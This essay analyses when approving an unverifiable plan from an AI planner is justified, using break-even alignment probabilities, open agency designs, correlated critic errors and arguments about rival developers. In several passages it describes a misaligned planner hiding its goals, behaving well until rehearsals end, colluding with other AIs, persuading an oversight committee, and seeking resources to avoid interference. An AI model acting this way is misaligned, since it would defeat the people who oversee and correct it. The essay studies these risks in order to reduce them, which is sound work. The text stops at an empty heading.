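# How much confidence in an AI planner's alignment justifies acting on a plan nobody can check

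## What does approving a plan that nobody can check commit a person to?

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes a course of action for people or other systems to carry out. People already use modest planners every day. A coding assistant, for example, lists the changes it will make to a program, and a programmer reads or skims the list before accepting it. The harder case is a planner that is more capable than the people it advises and is working on something large, such as a new drug, a diplomatic strategy, or the design of the next AI system.

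A plan's approvers are the people who decide whether to act on it. The plan is unverifiable if they cannot check its consequences well enough to rule out serious harm. Even a fully disclosed, clearly written plan can be unverifiable. For example, a patient can read every word of a surgeon's plan and still be unable to tell a good operation from a dangerous one.

If people can check a plan, the planner's motives hardly matter, just as a mathematician can accept an enemy's proof if a computer can verify it line by line. People who approve a plan that nobody can check have to judge the planner itself. A planner is aligned if it pursues what the approvers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else, possibly while hiding it. Competence is separate from alignment. An aligned planner can still make mistakes, and a misaligned one can give excellent advice for as long as doing so serves its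 goals.

### The open agency design

Eric Drexler's open agency model is meant to make the planner's motives matter less by dividing up the work. He developed its main ideas in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and named it later.

Earlier discussions of AI risk mostly concerned one powerful agent that held its goals and plans internally and acted on them directly. Drexler instead divides the work between people and several AI systems. People supply the goal as a prompt. Several generative models (systems that, like chatbots, produce text or other output on request) draft competing plans, most of which are discarded. Other AI systems compare and criticise the drafts, and people use those criticisms to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, on a budget and a schedule, while further systems monitor the work and report to people who can revise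 the plan. One of his examples is building a factory, which companies already do in roughly this way. A model of any capability could fill any of the AI roles.

Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) argues that people can use AI safely without trusting it. He lists conditions that make it hard for AI systems to collude against people. The conspiracy has to be large, and one defector can expose it. The systems have different histories and opposed objectives. They have few channels for communicating, make one-off decisions, and know little about each other's circumstances. He argues that good engineering already favours most of these conditions, since anyone who wants reliable answers will want competing proposers and adversarial auditors, whether or not they fear collusion.

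The design also makes the plan explicit. Other components have to act on it, so it cannot exist only in the internal activity of a neural network. Drexler regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. He concedes that people can interpret such plans only "with caveats", and those caveats are a large part of the difficulty.

### Where checking runs out

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, gives two examples of plans that a reader can't check.

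In one example, the planner outputs an enormous string of bits that will go straight to the machinery carrying out the plan. The reviewers decode it and find a method for making long strands of DNA. The strands supposedly encode a protein factory, which will help build a general-purpose nanofactory, a machine for manufacturing at the molecular scale. Everything they decode fits the stated purpose. The reviewers need to know whether the plan does all of that and nothing else, but finding out requires largely the same science they asked the planner to supply.

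The other plan, written in plain language, is to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, use them to build a protein factory, experiment with that, and keep going until the nanomachines are good enough for the job. Soares remarks that a real plan is "less like a story and more like a tree". Each branch depends on a result that nobody has yet and on how the planner interprets it. A reviewer can agree with every sentence of the plan without learning which branches the project will take, so approving it means approving the judgement that will choose them.

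Better tools for reading DNA would help with the first plan but not the second, because the dangerous part of the second plan does not exist yet.

Drexler's answer to the branching plan is that agents act in increments, monitors report the results, and sensible plans allow for revision. People then give many approvals instead of one, each with less left unknown, which helps when the steps are small and reversible. But someone still has to interpret the experiments. If the planner does it, the approvers face a smaller version of the same question at every milestone. Some steps, such as releasing something that copies itself, also can't be broken into smaller ones.

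Choosing among many competing plans also gives people less control than it seems to. One reader of Drexler's essay pointed out that even if the approvers could read four billion proposals and pick the best, their choice would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what they want. A plan for a serious task is at least kilobytes long, and the rest of its content comes from the planner. To address this, the reader suggested repeated feedback on pairs of drafts, which lets people convey far more about what they want but does not help them see flaws they lack the knowledge to recognize.

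Drexler would have other AI systems, as capable as the planner, search the DNA plan for the hidden function. There is decent evidence that AI critics are useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewing agent that ran on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched none from the human reviewers. But criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, against 3% for pairs of humans, so a panel of three AI reviewers brings less variety than its size suggests.

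Models' mistakes also overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Forecasting is the closest test of the approver's problem, since judging a plan means predicting its consequences. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions with known outcomes and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he gives as typical for human forecasters.

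Spiro's models are old by now, and none of these findings is about collusion. Drexler may well be right that diverse critics would find it hard to collude, but two honest critics with the same blind spot miss the same flaw, and the effect for the person approving the plan is much the same. Critics deliberately trained on different data and given different information might do better than the off-the-shelf models that Spiro and Kim's team compared. How much better is unknown, and it matters most when the planner is clever enough to know where the blind spots are.

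Soares objects that if AI is split into separate services, either the services are too weak to do the important work, or one of them is intelligent enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. Defenders of Drexler reply that his argument requires only that the services cannot easily cooperate against people, not that they be weak. That reply is fair, but it leaves the people approving a plan more reliant on the AI services that critique it, and they need some reason to believe those services would have caught a flaw.

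### Other grounds for confidence

Soares's examples are part of a broader challenge. He imagines a developer who is about to launch an AI system that could decide the future, and who is at least 50% confident that it will act well. He asks where even that much confidence comes from, and sees three possible sources.

Open agency relies on evaluating the output. With this approach, reviewers know what the system will do in enough detail that its motives don't matter. Soares thinks people cannot do this for any plan powerful enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI, for the reasons in his two examples.

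If the approvers understood the system's thinking, they could judge how the plan was produced instead of checking the plan itself. They would know which possibilities the planner considered and could see that harming people was not one of them. Soares doubts this because developers train modern systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and understand little of what happens inside them. He also expects trouble by default, since a system with almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid interference. He calls this the weakest of his three doubts, and he sees many researchers working on it.

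People trust bridges and airline pilots because of their long track records. For an AI planner, a similar record would mean that the system had done many similar jobs and its developers had trained out the faults. Soares objects that he knows of no world-changing action that has a close enough safe rehearsal. A system capable of the real action can probably tell when it is in a rehearsal, and a misaligned system has a strong reason to behave well until the rehearsals are over.

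Soares's doubt about precedent depends on the premise that early systems of this kind could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many of his colleagues expect slower progress, in which slightly weaker planners would already have carried out slightly smaller plans and left a record. Soares admits that he has trouble picturing such a world and is badly placed to say what would justify confidence in it. An approver who expects slower progress can reasonably give precedent more weight than he does. Researchers also combine sources of evidence, for instance by testing a tool for reading a model's thoughts on cases where they already know the answer, but the tool then has the same weakness as precedent when they use it on a planner unlike the earlier ones.

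### What a signature hands over

A person still approves the plan. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions, which helps show how much that approval matters. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to ruin them, though it could if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the system decides in practice, whether or not a person still formally approves.

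He compares this to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind and ignore the king's. In the AI version, from the scenario *AI 2027*, an American system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and a human oversight committee lets it through. The committee members could object, but each time they have done so before, the system patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, having only wasted time. Their behaviour is sensible if the system is aligned, but the meetings would look the same to them if it were misaligned and persuasive.

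A person who approves a single plan that nobody can check can be trusting the planner completely, and the decision may remain theirs only formally. A comment on Kokotajlo's essay describes a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on briefings that an AI system wrote, and calls this a disguised handover of decisions. An approver who knows the plan mainly through the planner's own explanation is in the same position.

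Another commenter finds the distinction hard to pin down, arguing that the employees of any company could wreck it if they all acted together, yet nobody says that the shareholders have "handed over trust". The commenter also doubts that anyone will ever make a choice that feels like handing over trust at a definite moment. This is a reasonable objection to labelling whole societies, but the distinction is easier to apply to an unverifiable plan, because there is a written plan, a date of approval and a person who can refuse it.

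Research on human oversight suggests that the person approving a plan can easily become a formality. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval means little unless the reviewer has evidence, time to weigh it, and the power to intervene. Someone approving an unverifiable plan may have the time and the power but still lack the evidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level instruction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would then do. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop attending to what they approve. That happens mostly with many small approvals, and a single momentous plan would presumably get everyone's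 full attention. The loss of skill they describe is more worrying here, because people rely partly on their own experience of similar work to judge difficult work, and heavy users of planners do less of that work every year.

Approving the plan also means relying on the planner's aims and wisdom as well as its honesty. Kokotajlo compares the approvers to a charity's board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be truthful and obedient but still want to take the charity in a direction the board would not choose. A planner like that counts as misaligned, although asking about its aims would be worthwhile because it would never lie. Good aims are not enough on questions where nobody can check the answers, because the planner also has to be wise about those questions.

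Kokotajlo says people might still approve a plan that nobody can check because the alternatives may be worse, for instance in an arms race on the brink of war. He expects powerful actors to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits.

Suppose critics have attacked the plan and found nothing fatal, the researchers who study the planner's internals have seen nothing alarming but cannot say how much that means, and the planner has a good record on smaller jobs. More checking will not settle the matter, so the approvers have to decide while still in doubt, relying on their probability that the planner is aligned (the alignment probability). They need to be clear whether they formed this probability before or after seeing the plan, since a plan can be evidence about its author. Refusing also carries risk. Whatever trouble led them to ask for a plan continues, and a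 rival company or state with a comparable planner may go ahead with its own plan. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI strategy, uses the term "inaction risk" for the chance that someone else's system causes a catastrophe after such a refusal.

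## How is the break-even probability of alignment calculated?

When a planner's alignment is uncertain, the standard method in decision theory is to compare the expected values of approving and refusing its plan. For each option, the approvers multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. They then choose the option with the higher expected value. The break-even probability is the probability of alignment at which the two expected values are equal.

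The calculation needs three values. A is the value of acting on the plan if the planner is aligned, and M is the value of acting on it if the planner is misaligned. R is the value of refusing, which covers everything that may follow, including what rivals do with their own planners. The probability p is how likely the approvers think it is that the planner is aligned after they see the plan, since that is when they decide.

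Approving brings A with probability p and M with probability 1 − p, so it beats refusing when

pA + (1 − p)M > R

The left side equals M + p(A − M). Subtracting M from both sides gives p(A − M) > R − M, and dividing by A − M gives

p > (R − M) / (A − M)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is what the approvers lose by trusting a misaligned planner instead of refusing, and its denominator is the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one. The formula assumes that R lies between M and A. If R were below M, even a misaligned planner's plan would be better than refusing, so the approvers should accept the plan whether or not they think the planner is aligned. If R were above A, they should refuse even a planner they know to be aligned.

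Suppose A = 1, M = 0 and R = 0.95, perhaps because the approvers have a slower method of their own that would get them almost everything the plan offers. The break-even probability is 0.95/1, or 95%, because they would be risking 0.95 to gain an extra 0.05. Now suppose A = 1, R = 0 and M = −99, so that refusing would bring neither gain nor loss, and a misaligned planner would do 99 times as much harm as an aligned one would do good. The break-even probability is 99/100, or 99%.

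If R in the first illustration were 0.2 instead of 0.95, the break-even probability would be 20%. R might be that low if a disaster is already under way and refusing the plan means enduring it. Someone who is 90% sure that the planner is aligned should approve in this case but refuse in the first two. So no single percentage works as a threshold for every case, and a developer who announces 95% confidence in a planner gives the approvers only one of the four numbers they need.

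### An aligned planner can still be wrong

A has to be an average over an aligned planner's successes and its honest failures, not just the value of the plan succeeding, because an aligned planner can still misjudge the chemistry or the politics. In the 95% illustration, suppose an aligned planner's plan works 97% of the time and is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. A drops to 0.97, and the break-even probability rises from 95% to 97.9%. If the plan worked only 95% of the time, no degree of confidence in the planner's motives would justify approving it.

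Much greater intelligence would not remove the problem. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a superhuman system could predict only some of the consequences of its actions. In one disaster scenario they describe, side effects of rapid growth build up before anyone, including the AI system, recognises the danger.

Competence also affects M, since a more competent misaligned planner could do more damage. Greater competence therefore tends to raise A and lower M, so the break-even probability can move either way. In the 99% illustration, doubling both the benefit and the harm leaves the break-even probability at 99%.

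### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors have had a version of this formula since the 1970s, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be the good that treatment does a patient who has the disease, and H the harm it does a patient who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

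1 / (1 + B/H)

If the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold is 1/11, so a probability of disease of about 9% is enough to justify treatment. For an AI plan, alignment takes the place of the disease because it is the condition under which acting helps. The benefit B becomes A − R, the harm H becomes R − M, and the expression simplifies to (R − M)/(A − M).

The medical version usefully gives withholding treatment two values, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones, whereas R above is a single number. Refusing a plan may also be worth different amounts depending on whether the planner is aligned. If people refuse a misaligned planner's plan but keep using the planner for other work, it may do harm there. In that case refusing protects the approvers less than they think, so H is smaller and the break-even probability is lower. This adjustment mostly goes away if refusing means switching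 the planner off.

Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds for the probability of disease from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. The doctor should do nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. Likewise, another month of examining a planner is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision.

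Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the classic formula requires the probability of disease and the value of each outcome to be independent. This fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. For example, doctors diagnose recurrent blood clots only once a new clot has appeared, so including the clot in both the probability and the outcome values counts it twice. Approvers could easily make the same mistake by calling a planner misaligned whenever its plan was likely to end badly, and then also lowering A for bad endings. The chance that an aligned planner's plan fails should lower A but not p.

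### Whose gains and losses count

The formula works with either a company's values or humanity's, but the two can give very different break-even probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supposed that an AI system is misaligned and would seek power in ways nobody intended, then asked why anyone would deploy it.

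His answer has two parts, which correspond roughly to p and to the three values. The first is what the decision-makers believe about the system. They may have tested it too little, lacked good tools or had no experience of such failures, or the system may have deceived them. The second is the benefits and harms they consider. Profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery and the wish to beat a competitor all favour deployment. Legal liability, reputational damage, fear for their own families and concern for everyone else count against it.

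A company can earn money from a misaligned system for years before anything goes wrong, or its managers may expect any trouble to be small and containable. Both make M look better to the company than it is for everyone else. Suppose that in the 99% illustration, the company's owners receive the whole benefit but bear only a hundredth of the harm. Their M is −0.99, and their break-even probability is about 50%. They could honestly estimate a 60% probability of alignment, calculate correctly, and approve a plan that is a terrible bet for the public.

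Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because a large enough AI disaster would also harm the people who caused it, perhaps immediately. That gives them a reason to be careful that emitters lack, but it may not be enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Growiec and Prettner add that a handful of political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that these leaders' careers suggest an unusual tolerance for danger.

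Carlsmith calls his framework a toy model, and real decision-makers need not calculate anything. He also cautions that pharmaceutical companies compete hard without any obvious collapse in drug safety, possibly because regulation and liability make them pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. In the formula, legal liability for damage brings a company's M closer to society's.

### How much is survival worth?

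Even someone who counts everybody's losses has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by Jones, an economist at Stanford, is the most careful attempt to do this. He considers an AI technology that would make people much richer but carries a one-time, immediate risk of killing everyone, and he calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Because he sets the value of being dead at zero, his cutoff is the formula above with M = 0. The break-even probability is R/A, and the acceptable risk is 1 − R/A.

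The break-even probability depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. Jones assumes that the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI, and calculates the break-even probability for 10% growth and for an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He then repeats both calculations assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

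| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If misalignment means extinction and everything else goes well, the first column of results corresponds to break-even probabilities of 65%, 95.1% and 98.1%.

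The 7.1% entry is surprising because it means turning down infinite wealth over an 8% risk. Americans' choices about dangerous jobs and similar risks suggest that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. With a coefficient of 2, that puts wellbeing today at 6 on a scale with a maximum of 7. Infinite consumption would raise it from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

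The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because they are measured in the same units as the thing at risk, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk a lot in the lower two rows. Someone with those preferences should give far more weight to a planner's promise to cure cancer than to its promise to make everyone rich.

A simpler model in the same paper shows how sensitive these results are to the assumptions. Jones supposes that AI produces 10% growth for as long as people run it, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. At a coefficient of 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, with either coefficient. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

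Growiec and Prettner do a similar calculation with 30% growth and get much more extreme results. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% at a coefficient of 1, 0.28% at 1.5, and about 0.001% at 2. The last two figures deserve less weight than Jones's. They assume that people already consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing, so with a coefficient of 2 almost everyone is already close to the maximum possible wellbeing. That implies that a year of life is worth some 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six, based on what people actually pay to avoid danger.

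In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of money. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise that to about 1,400. Launching it then increases their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. In the terms used here, A = 1,400, M = 0 and R = 40, so the break-even probability is about 3%. If the technology added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 67%.

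Bostrom's sum deliberately leaves out people not yet born, and this matters even more than the 1,400 years, because extinction would also remove every later generation. If those lives count, and refusing does not endanger them, they add the same very large amount to both A and R, so R/A rises towards 1. When Jones gives the far future nearly full weight, the risk worth taking similarly falls towards zero if there are no medical gains, but with such gains it can rise above 90%, because all later generations then benefit from longer lives too.

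One critic, in an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, accepted the arithmetic but described it as "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems", and expected people to quote it as an argument for speed. The reply was that a view confined to existing people may be one part of a sensible ethics, and that even those who reject it as a whole should know its implications. Both points seem right. Anyone who uses the 3% figure in a real decision has to defend leaving out future generations, because the calculation does not justify that choice.

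People can also pay to raise the probability of alignment. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

### Should anyone use expected value for a choice like this?

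An expected value is an average, and averages are most obviously useful to people who make the same bet many times, as a casino does, because later bets can make up for a loss. People who approve a plan that might kill everyone bet only once and can't recover from losing.

The usual defence of expected value applies even to a single choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of something. One condition is that a person who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, which few people want to give up. Another, continuity, is easier to doubt here. It requires that for any good, middling and terrible outcome, some gamble between the good and the terrible is exactly as attractive as the middling one, which means that a break-even probability exists. People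 who drive to the shops accept this about their own deaths, since they run a tiny risk of dying for a small convenience. Someone who thinks that no ordinary gain could justify any chance of human extinction does not accept it, and needs a fixed limit on risk instead of a formula.

The values assigned to outcomes can include risk aversion, so it is a less serious objection than it first looks. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. This shows that the added years are worth less to them than the years they already have, and he reruns his timing models with extra years worth progressively less. Jones's ceiling on wellbeing likewise makes extra consumption worth progressively less. It is harder to know how much risk aversion to include. Economists estimate it from individuals' behaviour, but Growiec and Prettner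 argue that people may reasonably fear extinction more than an equal risk of their own death, since humanity recovers from individual deaths by having children. Jones acknowledges this too. His model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, and many people would find the second much worse. Anyone who agrees with them should use a lower M and demand more confidence than his table implies.

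Some critics would decide without using probabilities. One way is minimax regret, a rule described by the statistician Leonard Savage. People following it choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what they got and the best they could have got. Refusing an aligned planner brings a regret of A − R, and approving a misaligned one brings R − M. They therefore approve only when R − M is smaller than A − R, which is when the break-even probability is below 50%. This amounts to always treating the planner as 50% likely to be aligned, however much evidence comes in. In the first illustration, they would refuse even if alignment were 99.9% likely. Minimax regret might be tolerable for people with no evidence, but it is a poor rule for anyone who has spent years testing the planner. Rules based only on the worst possible outcome also leave out the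 evidence.

Regret theory, a milder idea, keeps the probabilities and adds the regret people feel when they compare what happened with what might have happened. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* and *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* both apply it to the decision whether to treat a patient. Approvers would probably feel worse about causing a disaster than about missing a benefit, so regret would lower M and raise the break-even probability without changing the formula.

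Medicine also offers some evidence about whether people accept expected value in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors have not used the classic threshold widely because it looks implausibly far from the point at which they actually treat. *How do physicians decide to treat* suggests a way to tell whether the doctors are making a mistake. Few people can multiply 3.4578 by 4,678 in their heads, but nearly everyone accepts the calculator's answer. A doctor who still disagrees with the threshold after seeing it calculated is probably not making that kind of mistake, and may care about something the calculation left out.

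The hardest objection to answer is that p may have no firm basis. Growiec and Prettner say that nothing in history is close enough to advanced AI to supply the probabilities, and the experts they list put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from about zero to nearly 100%. False precision is dangerous here because a small change in p can reverse the decision. In the example with a 99% break-even probability, approving the plan has an expected value of −1 if p is 98% and +0.5 if p is 99.5%, and nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart.

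Carlsmith replies to such doubts that people bet on the future whether or not they write down a forecast. Refusing a plan is also a bet, and it makes sense only if p is below the break-even probability. With the formula, approvers can calculate that probability first, and then they only have to judge whether p is above or below it. Suppose their estimates of p range from 80% to 97%. If the break-even probability is 20%, they can approve the plan without settling their disagreement, and if it is 99%, they can all refuse. If it is 95%, their estimates fall on both sides of it, and they need either better evidence about the planner or a smaller plan.

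## Why would the presence of rivals lower the confidence required?

Rivals affect the break-even probability through R, the value of refusing the plan. When nobody else has a comparable planner, refusing keeps things roughly as they are. But if a rival is about to act on its own planner's advice, refusing leaves people with the results of that advice, which may be much worse. That would lower R, and with it the break-even probability.

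Karnofsky set out the choice in 2022 using an imaginary AI company called Magma. Magma expects to be able to build world-changing AI within a year, and it has between six months and two years to make that AI safer before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. If Magma puts its systems to work, even on curing cancer, they may be misaligned and take control from people. Karnofsky calls this "action risk". "Inaction risk" is the risk that a less careful company deploys a misaligned system while Magma holds back. The relative-risk argument is that Magma should go ahead if its action risk is lower than its inaction risk, even if the action risk is high.

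Karnofsky accepts this in principle, but he thinks both risks are hard to assess and would try almost everything else first, including deals between companies and government action against dangerous projects. He thinks knowingly taking a real chance of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system should be "a true last resort".

### Versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set a low bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that he would accept a powerful AI system that could carry out some "pivotal" feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

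Yudkowsky was explaining how little he means by "alignment" when he says that alignment is too hard, not advising anyone to deploy. He wants a real chance that anyone survives, and he thinks nobody is on course to provide even that. He expects that a developer who got that far could bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He makes the offer only for a pivotal act, one that prevents everyone else from building an AI system that destroys the world. If refusing means that everybody dies, R is close to zero, and almost any chance of survival is better.

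Ryan Greenblatt makes a milder claim in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He discusses a later stage, when people have handed most safety research and strategy over to AI systems, and those systems have to deal with outside dangers such as other developers' misaligned AI, hostile states and terrorists. He thinks these dangers might sometimes make it safer overall to let capabilities go beyond the level where people can stay confident of alignment, for instance if the extra capability made it possible to slow other developers down in time. But he also says that deferring to AI in a rush poses huge risks, and that buying more time would be much better.

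Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a version of this argument as policy. It used to commit itself to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. Anthropic says the situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, describe their first reaction to the change as "rather negative" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though they note that Anthropic did not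 weaken any protection it already had.

### What a rival does to the value of refusing

Let q be the probability that a rival acts if the approvers refuse, and s the probability that the rival's planner is aligned. Let w be the value of the status quo if no rival acts. On a scale where an aligned planner's plan is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, the value of refusing is

R = (1 − q)w + qs

The first term covers the case where nobody acts, and the second covers the case where the rival acts. The outcome in the second case is worth 1 if the rival's planner is aligned and 0 if it isn't. Because A = 1 and M = 0, the break-even probability is R.

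Suppose w = 0.95, the value of refusing in the earlier illustration, and s = 0.2, so that the rival's planner is probably misaligned. If no rival will act, the break-even probability is still 95%. An even chance that one will act lowers it to 57.5%, and a 90% chance lowers it to 27.5%. In that last case, the approvers should go ahead even with a planner that they think is more likely than not to be misaligned, provided they put its chance of being aligned above 27.5%.

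The size of the drop depends on the gap between w and s. If the rival's planner had an 80% chance of being aligned, a 90% chance that the rival acts would lower the break-even probability only to 81.5%. If s were higher than w, a rival would raise the break-even probability, because the approvers could expect to do better by leaving the job to the rival.

The formula also gives a rival's success the same value as one's own, and many approvers would disagree with that. Suppose s = 0.8 and q = 0.9, but the approvers value a good outcome only half as much if the rival brings it about. Their break-even probability drops from 81.5% to 45.5%, although neither side's planner is any safer or more dangerous than before. A government might have good reasons to value a rival's success less, since a dictatorship with an aligned planner could be bad for nearly everyone. But those reasons concern who should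 win, and approvers who rely on them shouldn't present acting first as a way to avoid catastrophe.

### Will a rival act?

Yudkowsky bases his claim that a rival will act on what is technically possible. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

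Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, puts more weight on motives. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he said that many people in AI don't believe in the risks, or don't mind them. He thought Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out, because they would be more likely to win and could recruit more easily. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the field. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), his own commentary on Anthropic's new policy, he wrote that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

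Recent events are somewhat more encouraging. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks while researchers developed new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace its work. So a leading developer can hold a model back despite strong competition, and at least one competitor may be willing to slow down too.

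This is still weak evidence about a real emergency. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but a company can pause releases without pausing development. Two careful companies also can't lower q much if a third, less careful one is only six months behind.

Approvers should also attach a date to q. There may be a 90% chance that some rival eventually acts but only a 10% chance that one acts in the next three months. Only the second figure helps approvers judge whether they have to decide this week, but they can easily use the first by mistake.

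### Is the rival's planner more dangerous?

A company that spends heavily on safety will usually assume that its planner is more likely to be aligned than a rival's. This is reasonable before anyone has tested either planner, but it can easily be wrong afterwards.

Two of Karnofsky's commentators imagine a careful firm with a 10% chance of producing an aligned system and a less careful rival with a 4% chance. The careful firm then tests its system. The commentators suppose that in more than half of cases the results lower its estimated chance of alignment to below 4%, and it should then prefer to let the rival go first.

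Most planners with a 10% chance of being aligned are misaligned, and a good test will usually show it. Suppose that aligned planners pass the test 90% of the time and misaligned ones pass 20% of the time. Out of 100 planners like the careful firm's, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass, while 90 are misaligned and 18 of those pass. A planner that passes therefore has a 9 in 27 chance of being aligned, or 33%. Of the 73 that fail, only one is aligned, so a planner that fails has a 1.4% chance. The careful firm would therefore end up below its rival's 4% nearly three-quarters of the time, even though it is more careful.

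The commentators also consider a rival that puts three-quarters as much into alignment, and in that case the careful firm prefers the rival's system about 30% of the time. The problem remains even when both firms are good at alignment. If their chances were 90% and 80%, the careful firm's planner would fail the test above 17% of the time, and after a failure the firm would be only 53% confident in it.

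A reasonable reply is that a failed test is also evidence about the rival. If both firms train their planners in similar ways, the careful firm's failure should lower its estimate of s as well as p, and it may still have the better planner. Also, disaster is nearly certain whether the chance of alignment is 1.4% or 4%, so the firm should put its effort into preventing it in both cases. But the example shows that a firm can't use its reputation for care in place of the test results.

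A careful developer can also stop being careful. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a "cautious" developer who moves as fast as possible to keep up with an incautious one is no longer cautious. If Magma skips three months of testing to get ahead of a rival, it has to judge the planner it rushed, which may be no safer than the rival's.

### Does acting replace the rival's risk or add to it?

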